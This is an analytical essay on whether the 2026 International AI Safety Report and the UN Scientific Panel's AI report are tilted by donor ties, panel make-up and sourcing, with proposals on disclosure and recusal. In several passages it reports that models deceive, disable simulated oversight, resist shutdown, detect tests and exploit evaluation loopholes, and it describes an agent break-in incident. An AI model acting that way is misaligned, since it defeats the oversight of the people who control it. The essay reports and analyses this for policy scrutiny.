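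A panel's make-up could in some ways matter more for a text than for an average of its members' votes. A specialist with one vote in 33 can move an average only slightly, but might write the whole first draft of a section. Colleagues who read the draft will probably correct its errors more reliably than its omissions, because they have to know the literature well to notice what is missing.

The 2023 study also suggests that the difference may lie in how far people trust theoretical arguments with several steps, since the concerned and sceptical groups disagreed about this. A panel with many concerned members may give more room to reasoning about systems that do not exist yet, while one with more sceptics would probably rely more on incidents and tests. Either panel could do this without making a false statement, and counting alarming sentences would not be enough to detect the difference.

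Having members approve a report jointly probably narrows the difference, as Ressa's remark about the UN Panel's report suggests. A few sceptics can soften a strong claim that most members would accept, and a few worried members can stop the panel from dismissing a risk.

### Panels of doctors

Medical researchers have tested the effect of a panel's make-up more directly. In a method developed at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, a panel of about nine doctors reads a review of the evidence on a procedure. The members rate from 1 to 9 how appropriate the procedure is for many kinds of patient, discuss their ratings and then rate again. The panel's judgement is the median rating, and a median of 7 or more usually counts as appropriate. Because the evidence and the questions are fixed, researchers can give them to a different panel and compare the answers.

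*Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compared two panels that judged when to use spinal manipulation for low back pain. One panel consisted entirely of chiropractors, and the other mixed several professions. The all-chiropractor panel considered manipulation appropriate in more cases. *Variations by specialty in physician ratings of the appropriateness and necessity of indications for procedures* (Kahan, Park and colleagues, 1996) compared members within mixed panels. Doctors who performed a procedure tended to rate it more favourably than doctors who did not.

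Differences like these can change a panel's verdict abruptly. Suppose the doctors who perform an operation rate it 8 for a certain patient and the other doctors rate it 5. If four of the nine panel members perform the operation, the median is 5 and the panel calls the case uncertain. If a fifth replaces one of the other doctors, the median rises to 8 and the panel calls the operation appropriate on the same evidence.

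These studies show that who is on a panel affects its judgement even when everyone has the same evidence. The same should be true of AI, perhaps more strongly, because doctors at least see how their patients do afterwards, while nobody can compare an estimate of extinction risk with past results.

The reasons for the difference may not carry over as well to AI. A surgeon who rates an operation highly may be defending a source of income, while an AI safety researcher earns nothing extra from each warning, even if their whole career depends on the subject being important. The medical studies also compare professions, which made little difference in the 2025 forecasting panel. A closer test for AI would compare people with different prior commitments, whatever their profession.

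The medical results also can't show how large any tilt in AI risk assessments would be. A one-point difference on a nine-point appropriateness scale does not translate into percentage points of extinction risk or pages on loss of control. Measuring the tilt would require the same experiment on AI risk, in which two panels with different members receive the same studies and each write a section.

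## What the reports put in, leave out and rely on

Until somebody runs that experiment, readers can run a weaker test on the published texts. If donors or advocates have tilted the assessments, the effect should show in the subjects the writers chose, the sources they trusted or the strength of their wording. Each of these could have other causes, so the most useful cases are those in which the writers gave a reason, or cited a source, that outsiders can check.

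### From 13 risks to eight

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report had 13 sections on particular risks, and the 2026 edition has eight. Bengio and colleagues dropped the sections on bias, environmental impacts, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the gap in AI research between countries, and added one on human autonomy.

| Subject | Safety Report 2025 | Safety Report 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
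|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Section | 8 pages | Several points |
| Cyberattacks | Section | 7 pages | Several points and a long box |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Section | 7 pages | Mainly a listed gap in the evidence |
| Fake content and manipulation | Two sections | 12 pages | Much of one chapter |
| Unreliable systems | Section | 5 pages | Several points and a box |
| Jobs | Section | 5 pages | Part of one chapter |
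| Human autonomy | No section | 7 pages | Several points |
| Bias | Section | No section | Several short passages |
| Privacy | Section | No section | Several short passages |
| Environment | Section | No section | One main point and a listed gap |
| Copyright | Section | No section | Passing mentions |
| Market concentration | Section | No section | Treated at length |
| Research gap between countries | Section | No section | Treated at length |

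The three subjects closest to catastrophe are loss of control, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, which had three of the 13 sections in 2025 (23%) and three of the eight in 2026 (38%). Their share rose because the writers dropped other subjects; they added nothing on catastrophe. In the 2026 edition, these three subjects fill 22 of the 51 pages on individual risks. The other 29 cover fraud, manipulation, unreliable systems, jobs and autonomy, so the edition is far from being a report on extinction. However, it has no section on discrimination, the harm that critics such as Raji have worried about most.

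Bengio and colleagues justify the change by citing consultation, the Bletchley mandate and the arrival of the UN Panel. Outsiders cannot assess the consultation. In his foreword, Bengio calls it "extensive" but does not say who took part or what they wanted.

The mandate supports a narrow report but does not require one, as the broader 2025 edition showed. The Bletchley summit declaration recognised human rights, fairness and privacy as well as the dangers of frontier AI.

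Bengio and colleagues also argue that careful analysis is most valuable where scientific understanding is weakest. That principle does not explain their choice of subjects very well, because they kept the section on harm from AI-generated media while accepting that the evidence on it is now robust. The word "emerging" does not explain the choice either. They still cover abusive fake images, which people can make with tools well behind the frontier, but they dropped the electricity consumption of the largest models, which is a frontier issue.

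The best of the three reasons is the division of labour with the UN, but the UN Panel did not exist while the 2026 edition was being planned. Planning ran from February to July 2025, and the General Assembly created the Panel on 26 August. Its members were only just taking up their posts when the Safety Report came out the following February. If the writers settled the scope during planning, they were leaving subjects to a body that was still under negotiation, though the negotiations were well advanced.

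The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI fills only some of the gap. It discusses surveillance, discriminatory systems and the harm that fake sexual images do to women and children. On the environment, it mainly acknowledges that standard measurements are lacking and points to a possible later brief. It mentions copyright only in passing, in a remark about training data and in a list of laws that may need to adapt. The full report, due in 2027, may fill more of the gap. Until then, a government that wants an international scientific account of AI and copyright has to go back to the Safety Report of January 2025.

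The narrowing is some evidence for critics who say that attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms. It is weak evidence of a tilt, because a panel with no ties to catastrophic-risk advocates or donors could easily have made the same cut, given the same mandate and a new UN body working in the same field. A published record of the consultation would help show whether donors influenced the decision. Their influence would be an unlikely explanation if most governments had asked for a narrower report, and a much better one if the request had come mainly from safety organisations.

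### How much of the UN report is about catastrophe

The UN Panel's preliminary report has 71 main points across its seven chapters of findings by domain. Four of these points mention loss of control, keeping control of AI agents, or attacks on critical infrastructure. A looser count that includes points on testing and supervising agents comes to about ten, or one in seven. About 20 points concern harms that are already happening, such as manipulation, surveillance, the exclusion of most languages, and chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts. Around seven are mainly about benefits, and most of the rest concern economics, governance or how the technology works. Another reader would sort some points differently, but no reasonable sorting would make catastrophe the main subject.

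The executive summary has a different balance and gives a much more alarming picture than the chapters. Three of its paragraphs cover the risks themselves. The longest, with nearly half of the three paragraphs' words, begins with a warning of "catastrophic outcomes" and goes on to agents that violate instructions, resist being shut down and recognise when they are being tested.

Many officials will read only the summary. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page offers it in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a July post on the security blog flyingpenguin, raised this problem and pointed out that people who read neither language miss the list of gaps in the evidence, among other things.

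News coverage went further in the same direction. The Express Tribune ran a Reuters story under the headline *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The story said that "AI task complexity" doubles every four to seven months, but the Panel had written only that one study found this rate for the length of certain software tasks. The Panel did not choose the headline, but both co-chairs had stressed grave dangers in the press release, so Reuters was not distorting their intended message.

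Summaries of risk reports usually put the worst outcomes near the top, with good reason. A danger that could kill millions may deserve a prominent sentence even if little is known about it. But the Panel has not explained how it decided which risks to emphasize.

### The Umeå critique

That missing explanation is central to the criticism by Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University. They argue that the Panel's priorities mirror the research of its prominent members.

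The number of main points does not support their claim that present harms get thinner treatment, at least in quantity. Their claims about order and method have better support. The Panel's chapter on what the evidence shows starts with capabilities that are advancing faster than measurement and governance, and ends with human rights. In the executive summary, the Panel writes that it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but it gives no test for deciding which are more pressing.

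They are also right that the text mirrors its authors' research, but it does so on many subjects besides catastrophe. The Panel repeatedly cites a study of AI and language inequality that one member, Anna Korhonen, co-wrote. A full-page box on why fluent text is often false adapts an article by another member, Bernhard Schölkopf. A third, Tuka Alhanai, is the lead author of a cited paper on African languages. Any panel of leading researchers will cite its own members, since they wrote a good deal of the literature. The pattern suggests that the Panel's make-up shaped the report and drew it towards several different subjects.

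Bengio's influence is visible in the same way. The Panel lists the Safety Report twice in its references and cites it in at least seven places. One of those citations is for the "evidence dilemma", so the Panel did take that idea from the Safety Report.

The critics' priorities also match their own work. One of them, Virginia Dignum, leads a policy laboratory on responsible AI and sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, as she discloses. She and her co-authors want more coverage of existing systems and of rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act. This does not make them wrong, but any suspicion based on a match between someone's priorities and research would apply to them as well.

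They also fear that calling current regulation inadequate will push governments towards arbitrary measures. Their example is a US order of June 2026 that made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide for 18 days. This evidence is weaker because the order came before the Panel's report. It can illustrate the danger, but not that the report adds to it.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel smoothed over disagreement. It did so on loss of control, but not on economics, where it sets out forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages collapse. On loss of control, it states that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more agency, and does not mention the experts who find such scenarios implausible. The Safety Report mentions them at the start of its section on the subject and cites several. The more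 varied panel gave the less balanced account of this dispute, which is the opposite of what one would predict from counting ties. The reason may be a shortage of time and space, since the Safety Report has eight pages on the subject and the Panel only a few paragraphs.

### The definition of AI

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, examines the Panel's definition of AI for signs of its leanings. The Panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio compares this with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It removed both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design, but the Panel's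 definition mentions neither design nor objectives.

He argues that this wording makes AI look like a creature with experiences of its own, which draws attention away from the people who build it. He thinks the wording reflects Bengio's concern with systems that behave in ways their designers did not expect. He adds that it suits the industry, because frightening descriptions of a product also advertise its power.

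His comparison shows a real change, but it does not show that Bengio caused it. The OECD had dropped the human objectives three years earlier, before either assessment had published anything. Computer scientists, including those who dismiss the risk of extinction, also commonly describe machine learning as "learning from experience". The Safety Report, where Bengio has far more power as chair, is more careful on this point. Bengio and colleagues define deception and similar abilities by a system's outputs and their effects, and add that they assume nothing about consciousness.

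The definition also does not set the framing for the rest of the text by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Salvaggio himself praises a passage that traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Elsewhere the Panel calls persuasion by AI "engineered, not inevitable", and notes that private firms make many of the choices about training, safeguards and release. His criticism fits the September press release better, where the Panel warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt "goals of their own" and knowingly break safety instructions. People choose those training methods, but a hurried reader could easily remember only that the agents disobey.

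### Whose evidence the panels use

The Panel warns that companies design most of the tests of their own models, so assurance of safety depends largely on their goodwill. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel then relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them without explaining how it corrects for this.

The clearest example is a box on cyberattacks, which describes flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Apart from one source on biological threats, the box cites only Anthropic's announcement of its defensive programme and a post by engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and took part in that programme. flyingpenguin calls this a closed circle of interested parties. The objection matters more than it would for most companies because some of the donors in this dispute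 own Anthropic shares.

The blog overstates its case by claiming that the Panel cited nothing later than Anthropic's launch material in April, since the Mozilla post it cited dates from May. That post counts security bugs that Mozilla fixed, which are harder to exaggerate than test scores. A better objection is that a group called AISLE had, according to the blog, reproduced Anthropic's showcase discoveries with eight freely available models. If so, the Panel left out relevant evidence and made Anthropic's lead look larger than it was. The omission did not necessarily make the danger look larger, because models with this ability are more worrying if anyone can download them than if a single company keeps them to itself.

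The Safety Report marks references from companies with an asterisk, which makes its dependence on them easier to see. About a third of the 86 works first cited in the section on cyberattacks have one, as do 11 of the 14 sources in a table of trends in real attacks. Some of those 11 come from security firms such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, which sell protection and have their own reasons to describe a growing threat. Only five of the 64 works first cited in the section on loss of control have an asterisk, although that section also reuses several company studies cited earlier.

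Evidence that does not come from companies often comes from organisations with ties to safety donors. Three of the UN Panel's six figures use data from Epoch AI, a major Coefficient Giving grantee. The Panel cites a paper co-written by Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, for the claim that models can tell when they are being tested. For deception, it cites a survey co-written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Both organisations have received money from Coefficient Giving or from a fund that Tallinn supports. Most of the Panel's 386 references have no connection to these donors, but those that do tend to support the claims that worry people most about advanced AI.

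How much this matters depends on the kind of claim. Other researchers can rerun a published benchmark, and Epoch would soon lose its reputation if its charts were wrong. Deciding whether an odd laboratory result is an early sign of disaster takes more judgement, so a shared outlook can affect the conclusion more.

One passage in the Safety Report may reflect such an outlook. Bengio and colleagues report an Anthropic study in which AI substantially helped people with harmless tasks that stand in for making a biological weapon. They warn that earlier studies, which found little or no effect, had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, but they give no similar warning about the Anthropic study. They do call the evidence mixed, and they have a good reason to prefer the newer result, since models had improved. Still, checking the reassuring studies harder than the alarming one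 could tilt a report even if every sentence in it is true.

Forecasts cause a different problem. The UN Panel writes that if the doubling every four to seven months continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Take a system that can do four-hour tasks. To reach a 40-hour week, it needs a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings:

3.3 × 4 months ≈ 13 months

3.3 × 7 months ≈ 23 months

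The Panel's range therefore covers a wait of one year or nearly two, and both depend on the trend continuing. Tucker and colleagues list this figure among the forecasts, but the doubling is METR's measurement of past progress, and only its extension into the future is a forecast.

The Safety Report's outlook uses four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, and forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. Open Philanthropy funded some of the institute's earlier work on AI risk, while the OECD is accountable to governments. Bengio and colleagues treat a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030. If they had set out to alarm readers, they would probably have given the slowdown less weight.

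### Two claims against their sources

Bengio and colleagues write in the executive summary of the 2026 Safety Report that, in one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They add at the start of the section on cyberattacks that the agent placed in the top 5% of more than 400 teams, most of them human.

The 77% comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, as the details in the section show. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest. Organisers hid 70 artificial flaws in real programs, and according to DARPA, the teams found 54 of them, or 77%. The ACTION AI Institute, whose researchers helped build one of the entries, states that the seven finalist systems reached this figure "collectively". One agent could have matched it only by finding every flaw that any of its rivals found.

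The ranking does not fit this contest either. *SoK* (2026), a study of the challenge, explains that the teams had to build fully autonomous systems, so they were not competing against 400 mostly human teams. The sentence seems to combine two competitions.

DARPA now gives the percentage as 86%. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* counts the same 54 flaws against 63 challenges instead of 70, which probably explains the change. The different denominator is harmless. Turning seven systems into one is a more serious mistake, because it makes a single AI agent look more capable than the source supports, and it appears on the page that ministers are most likely to read.

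The second claim, about loss of control, comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which writes that deception by AI is "increasingly observed in practice" and refers to models lying and cheating to avoid being shut down. The source for this is the survey that Hendrycks co-wrote, which came out in May 2024, before the best-known experiments on language models that resist shutdown. A survey that old is poor support for a claim about what is increasingly happening in 2026. The Panel's main paragraph on loss of control, a few pages later, cites no source.

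Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had described better evidence more carefully. They reported that researchers had elicited fairly simple deceptive behaviour in laboratories. In one experiment, models disabled simulated oversight after being told to achieve a goal "at all costs". The UN Panel's executive summary includes the words "in laboratory settings", but the later passage omits them. The underlying claim is sound, but the wording is stronger than the cited source supports.

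Both mistakes make AI look more dangerous, but two examples are too few to show a pattern, and others point the other way. The UN Panel reports a "1,000% surge" in Mozilla's monthly security fixes, from between 20 and 30 to 423, which is actually an increase of at least 1,300%. The rest of the Safety Report's section on cyberattacks is cautious. It notes, for instance, that a system that placed in the top 3% in a contest for high-school students solved nothing in a professional one.

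Researchers could test for a tilt by drawing a few hundred factual claims at random, comparing each with its source, and recording whether each error overstates or understates the danger. Careless writers should do both about equally often. If 16 of 20 errors overstated the danger, chance would be a poor explanation, since a fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 20 tosses only about once in 170 attempts. The checkers would have to work without knowing which result anyone hoped for. This would take only time and library access, but nobody appears to have done it for either assessment.

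### What the events of 2026 confirm

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the Safety Report that current AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer combined two of the subjects the report had covered at greatest length, and happened sooner than readers of the report's cautious passages would have expected.

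This counts against the charge that the writers exaggerated how close such dangers were. Their emphasis on testing also looks sensible. They had warned that models were getting better at finding loopholes in evaluations, and had singled out an agent's access and permissions as affecting the risk. Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in the incident, and these are essentially the three factors that the Safety Report had listed.

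The incident is much weaker support for the gravest scenarios, partly because the two assessments define "loss of control" differently. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI that operates outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses it for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People stopped the agents at OpenAI, so the break-in does not meet the Safety Report's definition, but it meets the Panel's or comes close. A minister who read both texts could think that the disaster described in February had nearly happened by September, although part of the apparent change comes from the different definitions.

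The Panel also offers two readings of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious reading is that current training can produce agents that pursue their own goals and hide what they do. Better security would largely fix the first problem but might not be enough for the second. The break-in is consistent with both readings, so it cannot show how much attention governments should give to the risk of extinction.

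It also can't show that catastrophe deserved more space than other harms, because those harms were happening too. The Panel cites an estimate that people had turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes, and describes lawsuits over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Someone who thought the assessments should concentrate on children could claim with at least as much reason that events had proved them right.

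A forecast that comes true is weak evidence of whether the process behind it was balanced. Suppose a panel made up mostly of people inclined to worry warns of ten dangers in a year, and three occur. A more varied panel warns of five, and two occur. The worried panel's supporters could accurately cite a danger that only it foresaw, while its critics could accurately cite its seven false alarms against the other panel's three. Both comparisons depend on the panels' full records rather than on a single dramatic event.

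The example also shows that a tilt can make a report more useful. The worried panel differs systematically from the varied one, yet it caught a danger that the varied panel missed. A government would have been better off with the worried panel if that danger would have killed thousands and each false alarm led only to a few meetings, but it might well have preferred the varied panel if every alarm led to a ban on a valuable technology.

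## Rules on interests, balance and dissent

Both assessments have rules about their experts' interests, but neither body appears to have published any declarations made under them. A member's ties have to be pieced together from grant databases, lobby registers and newspapers, so the broad count of tied writers on the Safety Report's 33-person team is a range, from eight to 13.

### What UN Panel members must disclose

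The UN General Assembly requires every candidate for the UN Panel to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality, and members must continue to do so after appointment. Negotiators changed this rule more than once. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes a March 2025 draft that required experts to disclose their interests. The UN's June draft only encouraged disclosure, though it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final rule makes disclosure compulsory again but omits those three adjectives. Under this wording, a professor who believes that a safety donor's grant could not affect her judgement may conclude that she has nothing to report.

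The Assembly did not say who should see the declarations, although the same resolution asks for donors' contributions to be made public. The Panel's website has short biographies of the members and a FAQ that repeats the duty to disclose, but in September 2026 it had no page for declarations or rules of procedure.

The biographies that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published reveal some business interests. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, for example, and Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of a firm that sells AI services. But the biographies cannot replace declarations, because they seldom mention research grants and never list shareholdings or consulting fees. If the members had followed the rule, the UN should already have had the relevant declarations on file when Ahmed reported in September that it had acknowledged "conflicts", and it could have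 published them before a journalist asked.

Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that the Panel started without rules of procedure because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. In the climate panel (the IPCC) and its biodiversity counterpart, a plenary of all member governments sets the policy on conflicts of interest. At the AI Panel, according to Oweke, a bureau of two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs sets it.

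Bengio, who has the best-documented ties to safety donors of anyone on the Panel, would help write the rule on such ties. That arrangement is uncomfortable even if the rule is strict. The other members could fix it by insisting that all 40 members vote on the rule.

### The Panel's donors

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI needs donors because the UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and invited states, companies and foundations to contribute more. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the work on the Panel's preliminary report. The report lists two members of the Panel's secretariat under "Fundraising & Logistics".

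Tucker and colleagues point out that the donor list omits the amounts, the split between money and help in kind, and any conditions. A reader cannot tell whether the Omidyar fund paid for a twentieth of the work or half of it, or whether a government lent staff, who might have more influence on a text than money would.

None of the four donors is a major funder of catastrophic-risk research, so itemising their gifts would be a better test of government and technology-industry influence than of the charge about effective altruism. Other connections are also worth declaring. Panel member Yutaka Matsuo chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy, and Japan is a donor. The critics' publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received grants from the Omidyar Network, as its editors disclosed in one line under the Umeå article. A similar line in each Panel member's biography would answer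 many of the questions about the Panel.

### The Safety Report's principle

The principles the UK government published in February 2024 call for transparency about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". They do not specify what contributors should declare, who should check it or when an interest is serious enough to exclude someone from work on a section. The UK government (2025) later stated that the first full edition followed these principles.

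Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give each contributor's employer in the second edition, but its contents page lists no section on interests. Most readers learn little from an employer's name. A minister would have to know who has given Apollo Research grants to see why that affiliation might matter. The edition lists two writers, Stephen Clare and Girish Sastry, only as "Independent".

The rules on balance also differ. The Safety Report's principles call for experts across "a breadth of views" but don't define how to measure that breadth. The UN sets measurable limits, such as no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, but doesn't require a balance of opinions about AI. It could therefore follow its rules and still appoint 40 people from 40 countries who all agree about loss of control.

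### Is a prior commitment a conflict of interest?

Better disclosure rules would not settle whether to treat members' convictions like their income. People in medicine have argued about this for years, because the doctors who know most about a treatment have often built their careers on it.

Gordon Guyatt and colleagues argued in *The Vexing Problem of Guidelines and Conflict of Interest* (2010) that intellectual conflicts can distort medical guidelines and deserve as much attention as financial ones. A researcher who has spent years publishing in favour of a drug may find it hard to recommend against it. To limit the role of such experts without losing their knowledge, the group had a methodologist with no important conflicts lead each chapter of its guidelines on preventing blood clots. Experts with conflicts could help collect and interpret the evidence, but were not supposed to decide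 recommendations related to their conflicts.

By contrast, Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy (2016) argued in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* that beliefs, training and experience should not count as conflicts, because everyone has them. If they did count, an author funded by a drug company could say that all the other authors are conflicted too. Bero and Grundy also warned that the broader definition would exclude many of the people with the most relevant expertise, since scientists can't give up conclusions drawn from 20 years of work as they could a consulting fee. They would manage such interests in other ways, such as including people with different perspectives.

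Under Guyatt's approach, Bengio could explain the research on loss of control, but neither he nor the sceptic Sayash Kapoor should have the final say on it. Bero and Grundy would not count either man's opinions as a conflict of interest, but their approach would not fully clear Bengio, because his stake in LawZero is more than an opinion. Kapoor presumably earns royalties from *AI Snake Oil*, which give him a much smaller financial interest in the sceptical view.

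The rules of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, fall between these positions. The Academies define a conflict of interest as an interest, usually financial, that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A person with a conflict may not serve unless the Academies find the conflict unavoidable and disclose it. They use "bias" for a point of view that comes from a person's convictions or close association with a group. Bias does not normally disqualify people unless their minds seem closed, and the Academies deal with it by putting people with different views on the same committee. They also generally keep experts off committees whose main purpose is to review those experts' own work.

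The IPCC makes the same distinction. Under its policy, a person who sincerely holds a view and does not stand to gain from it has no conflict of interest, and the panel should manage strong opinions by choosing a balanced team of authors.

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 also requires committees that advise the federal government to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions they perform. The law does not bind either AI assessment, and "fairly balanced" is hard to apply. If 90% of experts held one view and 10% another, a fair balance could mean nine members to one, to reflect expert opinion, or five to five, to give each side an equal hearing. American courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the requirement.

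The Academies' distinction seems the best starting point for AI risk, because barring everyone with a prior commitment would leave few people who have studied the subject. Still, Guyatt and colleagues make a valid point that Bero and Grundy do not fully answer. The doctors in the panel studies who rated their own procedures more highly were probably sincere, and a disclosure form would not have changed their ratings.

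Guyatt's method is also harder to copy in this field. A methodologist who knows nothing about blood clots can still judge whether a trial was large enough and properly randomised. Nobody has an equally settled way to grade an experiment in which a model appears to resist shutdown, so a neutral editor would have to rely on specialists more than a neutral editor in medicine does.

### How other bodies disclose interests

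Tucker and colleagues compare the UN Panel with three established bodies. The table adds the two AI assessments.

| Body | Form of disclosure | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Searchable database of individual members' forms | Each person's declared interests |
| World Health Organization | Disclosure of members' interests ahead of meetings and reports | Interests disclosed for that piece of work |
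| IPCC | Confidential forms, reviewed by a standing committee | That somebody reviews the forms |
| UN Panel | Compulsory disclosure at nomination and afterwards | That the duty exists |
| Safety Report | A general principle of transparency | Contributors' names and employers |

Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to follow the medicines agency. A drug regulator has an easier task, because its experts judge one company's product at a time and a form can show whether they own that company's shares. An AI assessment covers a whole industry and a disputed theory about the future. The IPCC's confidential system would also improve on what is publicly known of the UN Panel's, because someone other than the member would decide whether an interest mattered.

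The Umeå authors combine disclosure with four other changes. Their five proposals are:

1. Publish a method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities and deciding what counts as consensus.
2. Publish records of how the Panel reached its conclusions, including meeting summaries and replies to experts' comments.
3. Set out competing views where members disagree, with consistent wording for degrees of confidence.
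4. Publish all members' interests and the details of donations, and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal and attention to balance among authors.
5. Pool donations, and separate the scientific work from a secretariat that sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate.

The Panel could adopt the first three proposals itself, while the last two need member states and the UN secretariat. The proposals mainly address the influence of companies, governments and the UN. The parts closest to the charge about catastrophic-risk advocacy are the request for a published way of setting priorities and the brief mention of balance among authors.

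Publishing records of meetings may lead members to keep their doubts to themselves, particularly if they work for a company or live under a government that dislikes dissent. Publishing summaries that report the arguments without naming the speakers would avoid most of this problem.

### Declarations and recusal

An itemised declaration would list each member's employer, grants, shares, paid advice and advocacy roles, with amounts and dates. It would make it visible if a chair favoured people with ties when choosing writers, but would not prevent it. For the Safety Report, 33 forms would replace the range of eight to 13 with a single number and show who paid Clare and Sastry while they worked on the report.

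Disclosure forms take little time to fill in, but some good people would refuse to serve if they had to complete one, because campaigns against AI safety advocates have made a grant from Coefficient Giving look suspect. The forms also miss indirect funding, such as when a donor gives to a fund, which gives to an institute, which pays the writer. Asking for the original source of any grant above a certain size would catch many of these cases.

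Disclosure can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. The effect may be smaller for scientists who sign a report, because they have reputations to protect. Even so, when a member declares an interest, somebody should decide what that member may do.

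A member who has a stake in a question is usually recused from it, to keep the stake from affecting how the group weighs the evidence. Narrow recusals would barely limit the writing team's work. Anson Ho could stay out of any judgement about the reliability of data from his employer, Epoch AI, and Charlotte Stix could do the same for tests by Apollo Research. Sam Manning could go on writing about jobs, where his employer's donors have no obvious stake.

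A broad recusal rule that barred everyone on the broad count from all passages on catastrophic risk would exclude at least eight of the 33, probably including several of the people who know the experiments best. Recusal is also easy to evade, since a recused writer can brief the colleague who drafts the passage. And opponents can abuse the rule by alleging a tie in order to remove a specialist whose conclusions they dislike.

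The chair's recusal would matter most. Bengio could give up his final say on disputes over loss of control and pass it to the two lead writers, Clare and Carina Prunkl, neither of whom has a confirmed tie to the main safety donors. Governments would then lose his judgement on the subject for which they most wanted it. He could still argue his case in the drafting sessions, and a lead writer he appointed might hesitate to overrule him.

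### Paired chairs and quotas

Pairing two chairs with different views takes effect earlier, when the chair and the writers are chosen. The UN already pairs its co-chairs, but by their countries' level of development rather than their views. The Safety Report could pair Bengio with someone less worried and require both to approve the writing team and any disputed wording. Two of its senior advisers are possible candidates: Arvind Narayanan, Kapoor's co-author, and Thomas Dietterich, who criticised the AI Impacts survey.

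Two chairs who disagree take longer to finish an assessment, and either could block a true sentence as well as a false one. The simplest way to cheat would be to appoint a second chair who is reputed to disagree with the first but doesn't. Whoever makes the appointment could guard against this by choosing someone who has already publicly criticised the first chair's position.

Quotas go further by setting the make-up of the whole team. Under the quota that Morse and colleagues proposed for the UN Panel, the main expert committee would have excluded people with current ties to industry or government, and each working group of 15 to 20 experts could have included at most three with ties to industry. The United Nations University (UNU, 2025) similarly urged scientific panels to draw on private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest.

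By Oweke's count, four UN Panel members have their main jobs at big American technology firms. The Oxford rule would have barred them from the main committee. Bengio probably could have sat on it, because the rule did not mention philanthropic money. Two of Robert Trager's listed affiliations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, have had grants from Open Philanthropy. Those grants do not make the proposal dishonest, but the omission shows that a quota protects only against the influence its designers had in mind.

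The same proportion would allow about five to seven people from safety organisations on a team of 33, so three to five of the ten specialists would have to leave. The team could still function if it kept the right specialists.

A quota by viewpoint would address the suspicion more directly, since ties are only a rough guide to opinions. The chair might reserve half the places for people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey. Candidates could get round this by giving whatever estimate would win them a place. Even if they were honest, a member who changed her mind because of new evidence would upset the balance, so the quota would give members a reason not to change their minds. A looser rule would require the writers of each disputed section to include at least one person who has publicly disagreed with the others. This would provide most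 of the same benefit without assigning anyone a permanent side.

### Minority positions

Only the government nominees can have a dissent recorded in the Safety Report, and readers of the UN Panel's text cannot see which points lacked support. Giving every author the right to publish a minority position would partly correct this.

Morse and colleagues suggested a norm of including "all credible positions", but this shifts the dispute to which positions are credible. A majority could shut out a critic by calling their view not credible, or a determined minority could win equal space for a fringe theory by insisting that it is. Governments that want to do nothing can also quote a dissent as proof that the science is unsettled.

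If dissenting members could write a footnote, the others would have less reason to compromise, and the main text, which is all most ministers would read, might become more extreme.

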